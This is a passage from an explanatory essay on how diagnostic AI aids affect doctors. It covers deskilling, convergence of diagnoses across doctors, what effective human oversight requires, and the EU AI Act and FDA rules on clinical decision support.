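| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, although some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The more experienced doctors gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose a skill.

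The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that in Japan, too, doctors who used AI for some examinations maintained their detection rates in the others. But it cautions that the doctors did examinations with and without AI throughout the study, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of AI from skill they gained by using it.

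Laboratory experiments offer better control but cover minutes rather than months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Some people had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given each answer, until the researchers removed it without warning. In the second experiment, which fixed a flaw in how the first had excluded participants, people who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout.

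Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, so the difference does not establish that hints protect people's skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Later performance correlated more strongly with how much people had reasoned for themselves while AI was available than with how often they had asked for its help.

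The kind of explanation an aid gives may matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment on recommending exercises in which people did better on their own after explanations that contrasted one option with another than after one-sided explanations. That is some reason to show a doctor why the lawyer's findings fit cirrhosis better than cancer, instead of just naming cirrhosis.

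None of this research measured whether doctors become worse at thinking of diagnoses. The test procedure could help detect this, because it already collects a first list from each doctor before any suggestion appears. If those lists contain the right disease less often after a year of use, the doctors may be losing skill. The doctors may also be making less effort because they know suggestions are coming, so the hospital should include some cases in which they know they will get none.

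### Narrowing across users

An aid can widen each doctor's thinking while making a group of doctors think more alike. Suppose ten doctors each consider three diagnoses for the lawyer, and together they name fourteen different ones. After seeing the same list from the aid, each doctor considers five diagnoses, but the group names only seven. The aid would still pass a test that examines doctors one at a time, because each doctor considers more diagnoses than before.

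The danger is that everyone will miss the same disease. If three doctors each have a 60% chance of making the right diagnosis, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

If all three follow a program that is right 80% of the time, each doctor is more accurate than before, but all three are wrong together in 20% of cases. The earlier figure of 6.4% is too optimistic for real doctors, whose mistakes aren't independent because a hard case is hard for everyone. The comparison still shows how a second opinion can lose its value when both doctors have seen the same program's answer.

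Unlike the mistaken colleague in Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's reply, a program can give the same wrong suggestion to every doctor in a hospital. A colleague misleads the few doctors who ask for advice, and another colleague will probably make different mistakes. Allan Tucker similarly warns, in reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain, that a biased AI could make mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

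There seems to be little direct evidence that AI makes doctors' diagnoses more similar. The doctors in Harada's trial moved toward the AI's list when they saw it, so they probably also moved toward one another, but the researchers didn't report how similar the doctors' answers were. The evidence is clearer in creative writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, let some people use ideas from GPT-4 when writing very short stories. Readers rated those stories more highly, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Unlike a story, though, a diagnosis can be right or wrong, and doctors should converge on the right one.

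A test of narrowing therefore has to separate agreement on the truth from agreement on a mistake. For any two doctors, researchers can calculate

overlap = diagnoses on both lists ÷ diagnoses on either list

If one doctor lists recurrent cancer, an ulcer and cirrhosis, and another lists recurrent cancer, an ulcer and gallstones, they share two of the four diseases named, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The most worrying result would be if doctors who received a faulty list overlapped more and nobody in the group named the right disease in a larger share of cases.

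A hospital could then try giving a second doctor no list, or a list from a different model, and see whether at least one of the two names the right disease more often. A different model may help less if both models tend to miss the same diseases.

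## Whether the person is still overseeing the machine

Oversight is a safeguard, so it should be judged by how well it works when the machine is wrong. A doctor who chooses a diagnosis from a program's list is not overseeing the program in any useful sense if they could not have noticed its mistake, even though the hospital can truthfully say that a human made the decision.

### What oversight requires

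*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and lists four conditions a person must meet to do that. The person must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough to recognize the risk and what would reduce it (epistemic access), be able to make a decision and carry it out (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The first three together also make someone morally responsible. On this account, a hospital that gives a doctor no real means of catching an error can't fairly blame the doctor for missing it.

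To oversee a diagnostic aid, a doctor needs an independent basis for judgment, the ability to detect errors, the authority to refuse its advice and enough time.

The doctor's independent basis for judging the program's list comes mostly from the patient. A doctor who has felt the lawyer's irregular liver and written down a first hypothesis has something to compare with the list. A program could weaken this basis without suggesting any diagnosis, for example by leaving the spider nevi out of a summary of the examination. The doctor would then find it hard to judge even an excellent list.

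Detecting errors in a list of possible diseases is harder than it looks. The doctor can check whether a listed disease fits the findings, for example by recognizing that gallstones don't explain an irregular liver. But if the list leaves out the right disease, the doctor has to think of it unaided, which is the difficulty the aid was meant to solve.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the detection of errors. People can come to demand less evidence as they use a system. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, demanded less evidence in the second half than in the first. People who worked alone, or who explored the evidence without a recommendation, showed no such change. If a hospital measured how much evidence its doctors demand only when it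 introduced a program, it could miss a later drop.

The doctor's authority to refuse has to be real, unlike the "pseudo-options" Sterz and colleagues describe, such as a stop button that doesn't work. When the AI offers a list of diagnoses, refusing means writing down one that isn't on it. A record system might accept any listed disease with one click but require a written justification for anything else. The doctor could still write an unlisted diagnosis such as "cirrhosis", but Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to report their overrides may let a bad output stand because they expect trouble defending the change. Asking for a short reason whether or not the diagnosis is listed would remove the imbalance.

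Lack of time undermines this oversight, and a list takes longer to check than a single answer. If comparing each disease with the findings takes a minute, checking a list of five uses half of a ten-minute appointment.

The doctor using an AI can share the work of overseeing it with others. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who do a task with AI from people who oversee how the task is done. In their example, a program marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist uses the marks to make a diagnosis, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for changes in the program's performance. The two roles can overlap, since Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist's correction of an AI-written report as real-time oversight.

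The distinction is useful because it suggests who can find missing diagnoses. A doctor who sees one list without cirrhosis has little reason to suspect an omission, but an auditor who looks up the last 200 patients with confirmed cirrhosis can count how many of their lists left it out.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three levels of success, each more demanding than the last. At the first, people take over when the AI fails. At the second, they catch its individual errors. At the third, they rely on it selectively enough that person and AI together do better than either alone. Doctors in the trials of language models mostly fell short of the third level, because the model alone usually scored higher than the doctors who used it.

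### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments have made human oversight a condition for using algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasized human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green objects that, according to most research, people cannot do what these policies expect of them.

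People are poor at telling when to follow an algorithm and when not to, and they can trust it too little as well as too much. Green cites a study of London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people.

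Some official guidance treats regular disagreement as a sign that a person is really deciding. Green replies that if an algorithm is so unreliable that people must keep overriding it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Requiring oversight can make a bad algorithm look safe. It also shifts blame to the people overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The maker of a diagnostic aid could defend itself even more easily by saying that the program only offered options and the doctor chose.

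Green's evidence comes largely from risk scores and recommendations, so it doesn't show that lists of alternatives fail in the same way. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green considers several designs promising, including tools that support a decision without recommending one, and asking people for a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's. The critique therefore doesn't rule out an aid that suggests alternatives, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use one.

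### Evaluators who agreed with the machine

A field experiment outside medicine shows how hard it is to tell from people's agreement with an AI whether they are still overseeing it. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a health equity competition, making 3,002 decisions in all. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

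Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them, especially when the AI recommended rejection. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, puts the agreement rates at roughly 75% with AI and 54% without it.

The 54% comes from people who never saw the recommendations, so it measures agreement by coincidence, which should be high with only two possible answers. The AI's influence is the remaining 21 points or so. Some of that influence was probably helpful, because evaluators who saw a bare recommendation made better decisions than those without AI, as judged against a panel of four experts.

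Adding a rationale didn't improve decisions further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, which says that explanations suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. Evaluators who read the rationales turned down more proposals that the expert panel would have kept. The two versions differ on whether people given explained recommendations still did better than people without AI. The benchmark was also a matter of opinion, since nobody yet knows which proposals will succeed.

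This aid made recommendations and gave reasons for only one side. In *Evaluating the False Trust*, Biswas and colleagues (2026) compared one-sided explanations with arguments both for and against the AI's answer. One-sided explanations made people accept the answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This partly supports including the column of poorly fitting findings in the lawyer's redesigned list.

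### The doctor still chooses

A defender of aids that suggest alternatives can argue that these failures come from showing people a finished answer. A list of seven diseases gives the doctor no single answer to approve. To choose one, the doctor has to use something that isn't in the list, such as how the lawyer's liver feels or what he admits about his drinking. The doctor can also reject every disease on the list, and can explain the final choice to the patient by citing findings rather than the program.

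Having a choice may also affect how people see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of decision support for people overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and they saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. People who feel an outcome depends on them have more reason to look carefully.

This is a good argument for lists whose options people actually compare, but it is weaker when the list already ranks the options for them. Spitzer's radiologists had five ranked diagnoses to choose from and still often gave a wrong top answer. People can also feel responsible without being able to prevent a mistake. The test of oversight is whether the doctor would have chosen differently if the patient's findings had been different, and offering several options doesn't guarantee that.

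### Whoever writes the list sets the limits

A critic can accept that argument and still say that the doctor has deferred to the program about which diseases to consider, if not about which one to diagnose. Suppose the program lists gallstones, an ulcer, stomach cancer and pancreatitis. The doctor compares each one with the lawyer's findings, rejects three, and orders sensible tests for the fourth. The record shows careful judgment at every step, but the doctor never asked why these four diseases were on the list.

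This kind of deference is harder to notice than copying. Someone who has just rejected three of a program's four suggestions is likely to feel independent of it. The mechanics who barely noticed missing branches in a fault tree show that experience gives only limited protection. Green cites related experiments in which people made simulated decisions about defendants. Those who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, and didn't realize the score had changed what they paid attention to.

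Yet limiting someone's choice can make them more accurate. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the machine offers a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise a person picks from the set. On some tasks, people who could pick only from the set did better than people who could choose anything. Where a person makes the choice,

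accuracy = share of sets that contain the right answer × how often the person picks it from those sets

In an invented example, the system's shortlist includes the right diagnosis 95% of the time and the doctor then picks it 85% of the time, so accuracy is about 81%. A doctor who is right 70% of the time alone would gain a lot from being restricted to the shortlist. But in the 5% of cases where the shortlist omits the right diagnosis, the doctor is certain to be wrong, however good their judgment. The 95% is also an average over cases like those used to set up the system, so it could be much lower for patients with unusual diseases. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits classifying skin lesions better than general medicine.

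The critic also has to account for the limits of memory. Without a program, a doctor still chooses from the diseases that come to mind, and the right one may not be among them. The program's list does harm when it replaces the doctor's own, but if the doctor still makes a list, the program's can only add to it. This is the best reason to ask doctors to write down their own hypotheses and to make adding a disease as easy as selecting one.

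### When following the machine is better for the patient

Both of those arguments assume that the doctor's judgment is worth preserving. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical program, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%. If the doctors kept their own diagnosis every time they disagreed with DocBot, ten more patients in every hundred would be misdiagnosed than if they followed it.

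Doctors could do better by overriding DocBot selectively, but only if they rarely override its right answers. Suppose they notice half of DocBot's errors and correct 80% of those. This adds 4 percentage points to accuracy, but the gain disappears if they also override 4.4% of its right answers. That threshold falls as the program improves, to 0.8% for a program that is right 98% of the time.

In line with this arithmetic, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that, as far as knowledge is concerned, a practitioner ought to align their verdict with a superior AI system, though they worry about what this does to patient-centered medicine. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call this the deference approach and reject it as a general rule. They are equally critical of always overruling the AI and always asking another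 doctor to settle the matter.

Their example is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr. Parker prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. The program has compared the patient with many similar ones. Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard the patient's fears about bleeding. The full dose would reduce the danger from the clot, while monitoring would avoid raising the risk of bleeding. Dr. Parker might settle on a shorter course of treatment, which differs from both initial recommendations.

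Pozzi and colleagues argue that a disagreement like this is useful information. It can show that the two sides have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritize different outcomes. Treating either side as the authority discards that information, because an authority's word is a reason to stop looking at other evidence. They don't think human overruling is safe by default either, and cite a 2015 roller coaster crash in which a person overrode a computerized safety system and five people were seriously injured. A second human opinion can delay urgent treatment and may only add a third view.

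They also warn that a doctor and a program can agree on a wrong answer, which makes the doctor more confident for no good reason. They call this "false confirmation", a term from Rosenbacke and colleagues. A rule that sends only disagreements to a second doctor would miss every one of these cases.

Lists make this worse, because a list of ten diseases rarely contradicts the doctor's diagnosis. If the lawyer's doctor suspects recurrent cancer and the list includes both that and cirrhosis, it isn't clear whether the list conflicts with the doctor's diagnosis. The redesigned list for the lawyer keeps that diagnosis separate, which would make any conflict visible again.

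The argument from disagreement works better for treatment than for diagnosis. Dr. Parker can find a sensible compromise between two treatments, and the patient's wishes properly affect the choice. But there is no compromise between cirrhosis and recurrent cancer, and the lawyer's wishes don't affect which he has. Pozzi and colleagues also assume that the program is about as good as the clinicians. They call many claims of AI superiority inflated, but that objection weakens as programs improve, and it doesn't help a hospital decide what to do with a program that is better.

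Their point about evidence still holds for such a program. It can do better than doctors on average but worse for a particular patient, because it has only the information someone entered. If nobody entered the spider nevi, a doctor who has seen them has a good reason to disagree and can state it. A doctor who has entered everything and still disagrees, but can't name a finding the program missed or misinterpreted, has a much weaker case.

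Green accepts that some decisions can be left mainly to an algorithm if they need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. In such cases, too much human involvement could make the results worse. A hospital could reasonably adopt this policy for a defined group of patients after testing it. Doctors would defer to the algorithm, perhaps rightly, and oversight would consist of the tests and later audits. The audits would need diagnoses confirmed without relying on the algorithm, because otherwise nobody could tell when its performance got worse.

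Such a hospital should also be honest about the arrangement. In-Mind reports that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and warns that this can create unwarranted trust if the human changes nothing. A doctor's signature would have that effect if the doctor was expected to accept the AI's diagnosis.

### What the EU and US rules ask

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones. Sterz and colleagues explain that the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations", so a provider can't avoid the requirement by having the system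 present a list instead of an answer.

Under the Act's original schedule, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is the weakest part. Green cites evidence that this bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. The physicians in Pakistan who had just completed an AI course were still less accurate when the advice they received contained planted errors. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also warns that adding a human to a process doesn't ensure better outcomes. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14(4), which lists what overseers must be able to do, doesn't mention understanding a system's input. This is a serious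 gap for a diagnostic aid, because a doctor who doesn't know which findings the program received can't tell why cirrhosis is missing. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail, but Langer, Lazar and Baum describe standards for testing compliance as still in development.

United States law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must be for health professionals and must let them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Under guidance the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2022, software that offered a list of options could qualify, even if it ranked them by priority, but software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment could not, partly because of automation bias.

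The FDA relaxed this in January 2026. Under its revised guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with poor alternatives to avoid regulation. But someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate. If a program reaches that conclusion too early about the lawyer, the doctor sees a single recommendation that already reflects premature closure.

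The 2022 distinction also had a problem. Spitzer's experiment suggests that people may copy the top item in a ranked list as readily as a single answer.

Neither rule sets a standard for how doctors use the aid. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system but doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. The American exemption requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a suggestion, and a program can meet that condition even if hardly anyone reads the explanation. None of the 41 policies Green examined, which included a draft of the AI Act, required testing people and the algorithm together before use. A program could satisfy both rules even if no one had tested how many doctors think of the right disease when the program's list omits it.
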